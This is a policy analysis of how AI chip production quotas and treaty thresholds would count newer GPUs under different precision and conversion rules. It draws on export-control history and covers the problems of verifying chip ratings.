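Epoch AI's November 2026 index of the world's capacity to run AI agents includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Its weights depend on an assumption about what an agent's typical job looks like. If developers find a way to run agents with less memory, the right weights change even though the chips do not. Researchers would then have a reason to update the index, but if a quota used it, the update would change how many chips each company may make.

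### A draft treaty with two limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that sets its threshold for chip clusters at 16 H100s. The draft states this threshold as both 15,824 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 253,184. For the H100 these are the same limit, because 16 chips at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 make 15,824 TFLOP/s, and multiplying by 16 bits gives 253,184.

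For newer chips they are different limits. The table divides each one by the chip's dense FP16 rating or its TPP.

| Chip | Chips within 15,824 TFLOP/s at FP16 | Chips within a TPP of 253,184 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| B300 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Rubin | 3.96 | 1.8 |

An owner of three Rubins would be within the FLOP/s limit but well over the TPP limit, because TPP uses Rubin's FP8 or FP4 speed while the FLOP/s limit of 15,824 TFLOP/s is an FP16 figure. If someone applied that limit to Rubin's FP8 rating of 17,500 TFLOP/s, even a single chip would exceed it.

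The numbers are also easy to confuse because 15,824 is both the combined FP16 speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s and the TPP of one H100 calculated from its FP16 speed. A reader who mistook the combined speed for a TPP would put the limit at one H100 instead of 16.

MIRI could remove the conflict by keeping only the TPP figure and its formula, or by keeping the FLOP/s figure and specifying dense FP16. The TPP version is stricter on chips that are especially fast in short formats. The FP16 version would let the 8-bit and 4-bit speed of a permitted cluster rise with each new generation of chips.

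## How many chips would each conversion rule allow under one quota?

A quota of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 247,000 Rubin GPUs if the regulator counted 16-bit operations, but only about 57,000 if it treated each of Rubin's 4-bit operations as equal to one of the H100's 8-bit operations. Both counts use dense ratings, so sparsity doesn't contribute to the difference. Switching from the first rule to the second would have the same effect on Rubin production as cutting the quota by more than three quarters.

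### The arithmetic

Under any rule, the number of chips allowed is:

chips = 1,000,000 × H100's score / new chip's score

For dense FP8, the H100 scores 1.979 PFLOP/s and Rubin 17.5, so the quota allows 1,000,000 × 1.979 / 17.5 ≈ 113,000 Rubins. The table shows the same calculation for three chips.

| What the regulator counts | B200s allowed | B300s allowed | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 | 396,000 | 396,000 | 247,000 |
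| Dense FP8 | 396,000 | 396,000 | 113,000 |
| TPP (operations × bits, best format) | 396,000 | 264,000 | 113,000 |
| Dense FP4, against the H100's dense FP8 | 198,000 | 132,000 | 57,000 |
| Highest advertised rating, against the H100's dense FP8 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 40,000 |
| Dense INT8 | 396,000 | 11.6 million | 7.9 million |

The INT8 row allows absurdly many B300s and Rubins because those chips barely support INT8, but a treaty that specified only "8-bit operations" would permit that count. The row for advertised ratings allows too few, since it compares the new chips' sparse figures with a dense figure for the H100. If the quota were based on the H100's sparse rating of 3.958 PFLOP/s, it would allow 79,000 Rubins.

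TPP allows a third fewer B300s than FP8 does, because the B300's extra speed is all in FP4.

The conversion rule also changes the measured size of the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts sales to date at 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which hold about 3.5 million chips. Those chips count as 8.7 million H100-equivalents in FP8, 10.6 million in TPP, and 21.3 million if each FP4 operation counts as one FP8 operation.

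### One fixed precision

The simplest rule is to pick one format and ignore the rest. Anyone can apply it with a datasheet, and a chip never gets credit for a format that nobody uses. Epoch AI chose 8 bits for its chip counts because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used to run models and, at major labs, to train them.

The weakness of a single-format rule is that speed in other formats doesn't count toward the quota. The 247,000 Rubins allowed under an FP16 rule could do about 4,300 exaFLOP/s in FP8, 2.2 times as much as the million H100s that define the quota. An FP8 rule would count that speed but not speed in FP4. It would allow equal numbers of B200s and B300s, though the B300s could do 5,900 exaFLOP/s in FP4 and the B200s 4,000.

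### Operations times bits

TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so a chip that runs faster in a shorter format gains less in score than in speed. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but its TPP is only 1.5 times as high.

IFP objects that TPP treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable, which they are not for many AI workloads. For the B300, TPP's limit of 264,000 chips is a compromise between two cases. Those chips do two thirds as many operations per second as a million H100s if buyers use only FP8, and twice as many if buyers use only FP4.

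### Bits of information per second

In *Back to Bits*, Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) propose replacing the FLOP with a measure of the information a chip processes. They borrow from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which rates a channel by how many bits it can carry, whatever the message means. In their version, the inputs to a calculation are the message sent and the output is the message received.

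The quantity they use is mutual information, the number of bits that the inputs and the output have in common. A calculation that always gives the same answer scores zero, because its output reveals nothing about its inputs. A comparison with a yes-or-no answer scores at most 1 bit. To rate hardware rather than a particular program, they take the highest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce and multiply it by the number of operations per second. As an approximation:

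bits per operation ≈ the smaller of (total input bits, total output bits)

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers processes 16 input bits. An H100 does 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second in FP8, so it processes about 15,832 trillion input bits a second. Its TPP is the same number, because the "2 × bit length" in TPP is also the combined length of two equal-length inputs. The quota would again allow 113,000 Rubins. Hawkins and Vuduc see this agreement as a theoretical basis for a formula that regulators had reached by trial and error.

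The two measures differ in some details:

- **Unequal inputs.** A 4-bit weight multiplied by an 8-bit activation brings in 12 bits. TPP uses the longer input for both and counts 16.
- **Shared scales.** An NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits with its share of the block's scale. If the scales count as information, the quota falls to about 101,000 Rubins and 235,000 B300s.
- **Zeros.** A zero known in advance carries no information, so skipped multiplications earn no credit. Values that Rubin drops during compression have almost no effect on the output, which is a reason to count its 35 PFLOP/s and not its 50.

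The approximation also depends on what counts as one operation. A tensor core that multiplies 64 pairs of FP4 numbers and adds up the products takes in 512 bits and returns a single FP32 number. This is up to 512 bits of work if counted as 64 multiplications, but at most 32 if counted as one dot product. A regulator would have to choose a convention. BIS has already changed a related one. Its 2022 formula used the longer of the inputs and outputs, and the revision used only the inputs.

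A larger problem is that bits per second don't track how quickly a chip can train a model. An H100 processes the same number of bits per second in BF16 and in FP8, but a model trained mostly in FP8 finishes much sooner with almost the same loss. Counting in bits also doesn't settle how to weigh memory bandwidth. An H100's memory delivers about 27 trillion bits per second, 0.2% of what its multipliers take in, so adding the two figures would make memory almost irrelevant to the score, even though it is usually the bottleneck in decode.

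### Weights that follow silicon cost

A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so a regulator could reduce an operation's weight faster than its bit length falls. For example, each operation could be weighted by its number of one-bit products, which is 64 for BF16, 16 for FP8 in E4M3 and 4 for FP4. Rubin's highest score is then in FP8 (17,500 × 16 = 280,000) and the H100's is in BF16 (989 × 64 ≈ 63,300), so the quota allows 226,000 Rubins.

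Energy per operation in the TransDot design, which includes the adders, falls only slightly faster than the number of bits. Using this energy as the weight gives a very different result.

| Weight per operation | B300s allowed | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit products | 396,000 | 226,000 |
| Energy in TransDot | 289,000 | 121,000 |

With the first weight, the rule is close to an FP16 count, and with the second it is close to TPP. "Silicon cost" therefore varies with the design of the adders and scaling circuits. The steeper weight also needs an upper limit on number length. An FP64 multiplication has 2,809 one-bit products, so without a limit the H100's best score would come from its 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use.

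The argument for steep weights is that a 4-bit operation does less than half the work of an 8-bit one. That is true of the circuit, but whether it is true for the user depends on the job. In prefill with a model that tolerates FP4, a 4-bit operation is as useful to the user as an 8-bit one.

### A mix of training and inference

Instead of weighting formats, a regulator could define typical jobs and calculate how fast each chip would do them. For training with 85% of operations in FP8 and 15% in BF16, the mixed-precision formula makes a Rubin worth 6.8 H100s. For decode, memory bandwidth is a reasonable stand-in for speed. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s for a Rubin GPU, lower than the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported before the launch. At 19.2 TB/s, a Rubin is worth 5.7 H100s.

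Suppose the million H100s would spend half their hours on each job. The quota is then the average of the two chip counts.

| Job | B300s allowed | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 85% FP8 and 15% BF16 | 396,000 | 148,000 |
| Training, 85% FP4 and 15% BF16 | 201,000 | 106,000 |
| Decode, by memory bandwidth | 419,000 | 174,000 |
| Half FP8 training, half decode | 407,000 | 161,000 |
| Half FP4 training, half decode | 310,000 | 140,000 |

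This is the only rule so far that includes memory, and its results are less extreme because a change in one format affects only part of the score. However, the regulator has to choose a training recipe and a split between training and inference. IFP assumed a split of about 50/50 for Google's TPUs and wrote that half or more of AI compute goes to training, but companies do not publish their shares. Reinforcement learning makes the split even harder to define, because it is training that consists largely of decode.

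### Measured results

Benchmarks avoid the choice of precision, because each chip runs in whatever format works best for it. The November 2026 MLPerf training round was the first to include Rubin, and NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300 at equal chip counts. Rubin was about twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, which 1,024 Rubins trained to the target in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s in 8.03. On the other six tasks it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Rubin's ratings are 1.6 times the GB300's in FP16, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8, so the FP8 rating greatly overstated Rubin's speedup in these tests.

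To convert Rubins into H100s, a regulator would need a test that both generations have run. One candidate is fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a finished model. In an earlier round, NVIDIA reported that the GB300 was nearly 5 times as fast as Hopper chips on this task, and Rubin is 1.5 times as fast as the GB300. A Rubin would therefore count as about 7.5 Hoppers, and the quota would allow about 133,000 Rubins. This estimate is rough because the software changed between the two rounds.

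The measured gap is far larger for running models. NVIDIA (2026) published results for Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, which tests AI agents on coding and office tasks. The comparison requires at least 50 tokens a second for each user.

| System | Chips | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 48 | 2,210 | 46 |
| Rubin | 32 | 41,414 | 1,294 |

Rubin was 28 times as fast as the GB300 per chip but about 11 times as fast per kilowatt, because the Rubin system had 2.5 times as much power per chip. The Rubin figures are provisional. The speed requirement probably puts the GB300 at a disadvantage, since it served only one request per chip at that speed.

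If this test set the conversion rate, 264,000 B300s would count as about 9,400 Rubins. Under the DeepSeek-V3 training test, they would count as about 136,000. The H100 could not serve as the unit for the Kimi K3 test because Hopper servers struggle to run that model at all. A regulator could pick an older model that every chip can run, but the result would poorly reflect what people do with new chips.

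Even for one model, the ratio depends on the service. In *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis reports that a B300 in FP4 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 on long agent sessions. It also warns that older hardware can remain competitive when there are few simultaneous users but fall far behind at high throughput, a difference that a single ratio can't show. Benchmark scores also rise after a chip is sold. NVIDIA credits new training recipes and software, along with NVFP4, for the GB200's lead of up to 3.2 times over Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B. A quota based on results would therefore need a date for fixing each chip's score.

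### Separate quotas

If no single number describes both training and inference, there could be a limit for each. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, by Anthony Aguirre, propose 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set numerical thresholds. Their strict limits on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only two of the four set a strict limit in FLOP/s, at 10^19 and 10^20.

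Aguirre does not state a precision, but the number of chips the speed limit allows depends heavily on it. At peak ratings, 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 101,000 H100s in FP16 or 51,000 in FP8, and about 25,000 Rubins in FP16, 5,700 in FP8 or 2,900 in FP4.

These limits apply to use, and they are hard to turn into production quotas because a manufacturer can't know whether a B300 will train a model or serve one, and the chip's owner can switch between the two in an afternoon. Separate quotas would work for chips built for one job, such as the Rubin CPX that NVIDIA planned for prefill, but those are a small part of the market.

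A more practical version would cap both the total arithmetic and the total memory bandwidth of the chips produced. If the caps equalled the totals for a million H100s, a maker of H200s would reach the bandwidth cap first, at about 698,000 chips. A maker of Rubins would reach the FP8 cap first, at 113,000 chips, and leave about a third of its bandwidth allowance unused. Unlike any FLOP-based rule, this one treats the H200 as better than the H100. The regulator would still have to choose which precision to use for the arithmetic cap.

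### What is the cap for?

A cap meant to prevent large training runs should count the speed a chip could reach in training. For example, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. It would count a training run's operations either in the format used or as FP16 equivalents, whichever is higher, so an FP4 operation would use up as much of the limit as an FP16 one.

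The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at its peak rating, under the FP16 and TPP readings of the draft's cluster limit.

| Cluster | Format | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | FP8 | 366 |
| 3 Rubins, allowed under the FP16 reading | FP4 | 110 |
| 1 Rubin, allowed under the TPP reading | FP4 | 331 |

Counting by TPP keeps the delay close to what it was with H100s, while counting by FP16 performance cuts it by more than two thirds. Real runs would take longer on all three clusters, but the comparison supports counting short-format performance if the aim is to slow training.

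A cap on total AI activity would mostly limit text generation for users and agents, where memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the links between chips often matter more than FLOP/s. A Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B300 and 3.5 times its FP8 speed, but on Kimi K3 it was worth 28 B300s. No datasheet rating predicts that last figure, so a FLOP-based quota could limit AI activity very loosely even if the precision were chosen well. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but consider operations per second more important for training. They still limit each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 GB of memory, to make it harder to split illegal training among many small clusters. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit, and ten H200s would exceed it.

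### A US lead of 21 or 49 times

The choice of precision also affects how countries compare. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if everyone used FP8. If AI companies could use FP4, it would get 49 times as much.

The gap between the estimates comes almost entirely from one assumption. IFP measures all chips in B300s running FP8 and counts a B300 three times over once FP4 is usable. It assumes that NVIDIA makes 63% of US computing power, all of it on chips that support FP4. Another 7% is half of Google's TPU output, which supports INT4 for running models. IFP does not state the multiplier for TPUs, but a factor of 2 reproduces the result:

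0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.33, and 21 × 2.33 ≈ 49

China's total barely changes, because neither Huawei's chips nor the Hoppers support 4-bit arithmetic. Counting FP4 by TPP instead would give a B300 a factor of 1.5, and the same calculation would give a lead of about 28 times. IFP's earlier estimate in TPP was 31 times.

Two countries negotiating a quota would therefore argue about relative advantage as well as technical accuracy. Suppose they agreed to equal production, measured in FP8, and one made B300s while the other made chips without FP4. If FP4 then became usable for all work, the first country would have three times the computing power of the second, and neither would have broken the agreement. IFP expects FP4 to be only partly adopted, which would put the lead between its two figures.

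### When software makes FP4 usable

A fixed quota limits hardware, so better software can raise the computing power available under the quota. The 396,000 B300s allowed under an FP8 rule are rated at 1,979 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 5,937 in FP4. Rubin's FP4 rating is a smaller multiple of its FP8 rating, so 113,000 Rubins would go from 1,979 to 3,958 exaFLOP/s.

In practice the gain would be smaller. With 15% of the work left in BF16, the mixed-precision formula gives a speed-up of 2.0 for a B300 and 1.4 for Rubin. *MLPerf Training v5.1*, by the cloud company Lambda, describes a test on eight B200s, which are rated twice as high in FP4 as in FP8. Training Llama 3.1 8B in FP4 was 13% faster on average over ten trials.

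Even a modest gain matters when the quota has stopped other growth. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a threefold gain equals 14 months of growth in sales, and a 1.4-fold gain equals more than four months. The software would also speed up every FP4-capable chip already in use, including those made before the quota.

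A regulator could prepare for 4-bit training by counting FP4 operations one for one from the start, which would allow only 132,000 B300s. Developers who stayed with FP8 would have a third of the computing power the quota was meant to allow. The regulator could instead start with FP8 and change the rule once 4-bit training became common, but the new rule would reduce only future production. If makers had used the full FP8 quota for two years, about 792,000 B300s would already be in data centres.

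Changing the rule would also take political agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits on training and cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If a production quota followed the same procedure, the country whose chips gained most from FP4 could block the correction.

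## What would each rule reward chipmakers for building, and who checks the ratings?

After the US set export limits in 2022 and 2023, NVIDIA released chips that fell just within them, and the regulator took a year or more to respond each time. A production quota has no such threshold, because every chip uses up part of the allowance in proportion to its score. Chipmakers would instead look for useful performance that the score leaves out, such as speed in formats shorter than FP16 under an FP16 rule, or memory and networking under TPP. Inspectors can prove that a chip is faster than its maker declared, but proving that it has no undeclared faster mode is much harder.

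### Chips built to fit a limit

The October 2022 export rule covered only chips that met both of two thresholds, which eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives as 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 600 GB/s for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 met both, with 624 trillion operations per second and NVLink connections of 600 GB/s. For the A800, its version for China, NVIDIA could have cut the arithmetic speed by 4%, but it slowed the links to 400 GB/s instead. Lenovo Press describes link speed as the only difference between the two chips. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, as TechYes (2022) reported.

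Slower links were also enough to make the H100 exportable to China, although its TPP was more than three times the threshold. Lenovo's guide to the H800, the Chinese version, lists a PCIe card with 400 GB/s links and 3,026 TFLOP/s in FP8. By NVIDIA's usual convention that figure includes sparsity, so the dense rating is 1,513 TFLOP/s and the TPP about 12,100. The card's FP64 speed is only 0.8 TFLOP/s, compared with 33.5 on the H100's SXM version, but AI developers hardly use FP64. Outsiders could not easily learn what had changed. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*, Reuters put the link speed at around 300 GB/s, and NVIDIA declined to disclose the exact differences.

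A year after the A800 went on sale, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by replacing the link-speed test with limits on performance density.

Patel, Nishball and Xie published details of NVIDIA's next three chips for China 23 days after BIS announced the new rule, when NVIDIA already had samples. The table's figures come from 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

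| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's dense FP8 speed, at 296 TFLOP/s. But its memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, about 19% more than the H100's (Tom's Hardware, *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*). With the link-speed test gone, NVIDIA also raised NVLink to 900 GB/s (Guru3D, *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*). In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) judged one of the new chips over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, a gain close to the H20's bandwidth advantage.

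The next response came in April 2025, 17 months later, and targeted bandwidth, which TPP had left out. According to NVIDIA's filing, reproduced in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, exporters needed a licence for the H20 and any chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One group, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, wrote that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. In July, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025).

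The January 2026 rule makes this kind of design more difficult. It limits TPP and memory bandwidth, and it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published it, so a maker cannot qualify by designing a new chip to fit. The definition of memory bandwidth includes memory outside the chip's package but not memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices. The rule requires link speed to be declared but does not limit it.

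### What a quota would reward

Under an export threshold, a maker can freely sell a chip that scores 1% below the limit but not one that scores 1% above it. Under a quota, lowering a chip's score by 1% allows about 1% more chips. A maker with a fixed allowance would earn the most from whichever chip gives customers the most value per point of score.

A rule that counts only FP16 speed would reward chipmakers for building chips with less of it relative to other formats, because speed in those formats uses none of the quota. Suppose NVIDIA halved Rubin's FP16 speed to 2 PFLOP/s and left the rest unchanged. The quota would then allow twice as many chips. On a training run with 85% of operations in FP8 and 15% in BF16, each chip would average 8.1 PFLOP/s instead of 11.6, but total training speed under the quota would rise by about 39%, from 2,900 to 4,000 exaFLOP/s. As long as 15% of the work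 needs 16-bit hardware, the total cannot exceed about 6,600 exaFLOP/s, because the quota limits 16-bit speed to 989 exaFLOP/s (989 / 0.15 ≈ 6,600).

An FP8 rule, too, would reward makers for building chips with fast FP4 and slow FP8. The B300, with its fast FP4 and minimal INT8, shows that makers will shift a chip's capacity between formats even without a quota. A maker could also introduce a 7-bit format, run it fast and leave FP8 slow. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define the counted operation by a range of bit lengths instead of a named format.

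TPP removes most of the gain from switching formats because it uses a chip's highest score across formats. A chip can run FP4 up to twice as fast as FP8 without raising its TPP. If each operation were weighted by its one-bit products, FP4 could be at least four times as fast as FP8 without raising the score. If every operation counted equally, any FP4 speed above the FP8 speed would use up more of the quota, so chipmakers would have a reason to remove that extra speed. Under that rule, a B300 sold without FP4 would count a third as much as one with it.

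A TPP quota limits only dense arithmetic, so chipmakers could add memory bandwidth, memory capacity, links between chips and the ability to skip zeros without using up more of the quota. In an extreme case, a quota of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 6.7 million H20s, with the same peak arithmetic as the million H100s but eight times the total memory bandwidth. Cost would discourage this, since each H20 uses a large piece of silicon and expensive memory. But a quota low enough to limit production would leave factories with spare capacity, and buyers who mostly run models would pay for bandwidth. The quota would still limit work that is constrained by arithmetic, such as pretraining and processing new prompts.

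A rule that counts memory bandwidth, such as one based on a mix of jobs, would reward chipmakers for doing more work with each byte fetched from off-chip memory. Rubin's 3-bit weight storage already does this, and larger on-chip memory would too, because the chip would fetch less data.

The effects of a benchmark rule are the hardest to predict, because it would reverse makers' incentive to score well. Makers now tune their software for months to get high MLPerf scores, which help sell chips. Under a quota, a high score would reduce the number of chips they could make. A maker could submit results with mediocre software and release better software after the regulator had fixed the score. In its 2006 guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that software tuning can double an application's performance, and it chose a formula that needs no benchmarks. The need to advertise limits how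 far makers can hold back, since customers want to see fast results. A regulator could use the best result anyone has published, including in the maker's own marketing.

### Building 16-bit arithmetic from shorter formats

The ceiling of 6,600 exaFLOP/s assumes that only 16-bit hardware can do 16-bit work. In fact, a chip can build a long multiplication from short ones, much as a person multiplies 47 by 83 using single digits:

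(40 + 7) × (80 + 3) = 3,200 + 120 + 560 + 21 = 3,901

Multiplying two numbers by splitting each into k parts takes k² smaller multiplications. BF16 has eight significand bits and E4M3, the more exact FP8 format, has four, so each BF16 number splits into two FP8 numbers and one BF16 multiplication takes four FP8 multiplications. FP4 has two significand bits, so each BF16 number splits into four parts and the multiplication takes 16. The table divides each chip's dense ratings by these factors, with all figures in PFLOP/s.

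| Chip | BF16 rating | BF16 built from FP8 | BF16 built from FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | – |
| B300 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Rubin | 4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On the H100, this method runs at half the speed of the real 16-bit mode, so there would be no reason to use it. On Rubin, the two run at about the same speed. A Rubin with no 16-bit mode would average up to 12.1 PFLOP/s on the mixed training run, slightly more than the real chip's 11.6.

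Those figures are upper bounds, because the software has to split the numbers and FP8's narrow range causes problems when the numbers in a block differ greatly in size. But even if these problems halved the speed of the 16-bit part, the chip would keep almost three quarters of its training speed. The technique is already on sale in Rubin, whose tensor cores build their 64-bit results this way.

An FP16 rule that counted only built-in 16-bit modes would be easy to evade, because a chip without one would score zero even if it could build 16-bit results from FP8 operations. The regulator could instead count the rate at which 16-bit results reach the programmer, however the chip produces them. No maker could then push a chip's FP16 score much below a quarter of its FP8 speed without giving up the ability to do 16-bit work well. TPP does not have this problem, because it uses the higher of the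 FP8 and 16-bit scores. Building BF16 from FP8 divides the rate by four and doubles the bit length, so the 16-bit score is half the FP8 score.

### Who could check a rating?

US export control starts with the maker's own figures. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item and encourage them to attach information supporting the calculation. An official can compare a declaration with datasheets and advertising to find arithmetic errors and makers who give customers and the regulator different figures. This comparison cannot detect a chip mode that the maker keeps secret.

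CSET notes that chip factories lack the technology to screen incoming designs for TPP, so they rely on their customers' word. BIS therefore gave them a simpler test, which requires them to investigate further when a design has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Memory deliveries could help check the number of chips, since *How to Catch a GPU* points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. An inspector could compare the stacks delivered with the chips declared, but this would not show how fast each chip multiplies.

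The January 2026 rule goes further and requires an independent laboratory test before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It chooses a sample from each batch and certifies that TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed the declared figures. The applicant must also explain any change in the specifications since launch.

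Sampling detects widespread cheating more reliably than rare cheating. If 1% of a batch is faster than declared, a random sample of 100 chips has a 37% chance of including none of the faster ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. A quota agreed between rival countries would also need laboratories that both sides trust, which the US rule doesn't try to set up.

The simplest laboratory test is to time a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes 2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion FLOP. If an H100 does it in BF16 in 10 milliseconds, it runs at 880 TFLOP/s, or 89% of its rating. The laboratory would use random non-zero data so that the chip couldn't gain speed by skipping zeros. It would repeat the test in every format, including INT8 and any with unusual bit lengths.

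Such a test can only establish a minimum for the chip's performance. A result above the declared rating proves that the rating is too low, but a result below it may only reflect poor software or a low power limit. Firmware could also detect the test and slow the chip down, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. The laboratory could guard against this by using workloads that the maker has not seen, but it would usually still depend on the maker's drivers.

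MLPerf results add evidence from complete training runs, and a result faster than the declared peak allows would show that the rating is too low. But makers choose what to submit, and real jobs run so far below peak that a maker could substantially understate a chip's peak without the results revealing it.

Inspecting the silicon could in principle establish what a chip can do. An inspector who removes the package and images the layers can measure the area and look for repeated blocks such as tensor cores, but working out exactly what those blocks do is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against its design files as an open research problem. It also proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews for verifying how countries use AI chips. These could also work for chip design, since engineers would have to build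 a hidden mode and programmers would have to write software for it. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Features disabled at sale

The H20's rating depends heavily on whether a regulator counts the finished chip or its silicon. 3DTested lists its silicon as the GH100, the die also used in the H100. As sold, an H20 scores 0.15 H100-equivalents in TPP. If the regulator counted every tensor core on the die at the H100's clock speed, the same chip would score about 1.09.

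The 2006 guide called for rating computers as shipped and again after any upgrade, on the assumption that only the manufacturer or its agent could raise their performance. That suited large machines maintained by the seller's engineers. Millions of chips are harder to track, and software could upgrade them after sale. Under a rule that counted every operation equally, a maker could sell 396,000 B300s a year with FP4 turned off, instead of 132,000 with it on, and then turn on FP4 in all of them.

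Recalculation would catch this only if the regulator found out about the update. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a critique from the US think tank IAPS, argues that BIS has almost no leverage once chips are in China, because it cannot switch them off remotely and a buyer may not need a second shipment.

Counting everything on the silicon would remove the incentive to lock features, but it would penalise makers for defects. Few dies come out perfect, so NVIDIA ships the H100 with some tensor cores disabled, and counting them would raise its score by 9%. A compromise would be to ignore a disabled unit only if the maker has disabled it permanently, for example by burning out a connection inside the chip, and a laboratory has tried and failed to turn it back on.

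### Changing the weights

Any rule will need revising, and the time between past revisions has varied widely. Composite Theoretical Performance, the 1991 export formula, lasted almost 15 years. Replacing it took agreement among all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the old formula's treatment of short numbers was one reason for the change. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) credits the replacement with removing "the inflation introduced by short word length operands". BIS, acting alone, rewrote its 2022 chip formula after just over a year, partly because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year.

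Chipmakers have a say in these formulas. A committee of industry and government representatives developed Adjusted Peak Performance, and BIS worked with the same committee on the definition of TPP. The companies know best how their chips work, but under a quota they would help decide how many they could make.

Advance notice of a rule change would also give makers time to plan around it. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a suggestion to delay such rules for longer, arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. A yearly quota would limit stockpiling, but makers could still change the order in which they build their chips. For example, a switch from FP8 to TPP would raise the B300's score by half and leave Rubin's the same. With enough notice, a maker of both could build B300s in the last year under the old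 rule and Rubins in the first year under the new one, so the switch would not use up any more of its quota.

The most contentious decision is whether a new weight should apply to chips already counted. If it doesn't, makers can plan with confidence, but every chip built under the old rule keeps its low score. If it does, the excess has to come out of future allowances. If a regulator switched from an FP8 quota to counting FP4 operations one for one after two years, the 792,000 B300s already built would equal six years of quota, and the makers would have to stop production for four years to get back within the limit. If the regulator rescored them by TPP instead, the makers would have to stop for one year.

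NVIDIA's losses on the H20 suggest how companies would react to a sudden change. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments after a new licence requirement cut demand for that one chip. The threat of rescoring could still be useful, because a maker that expected FP4 to count for more later would have less reason to add FP4 speed just because the current rule left it out.
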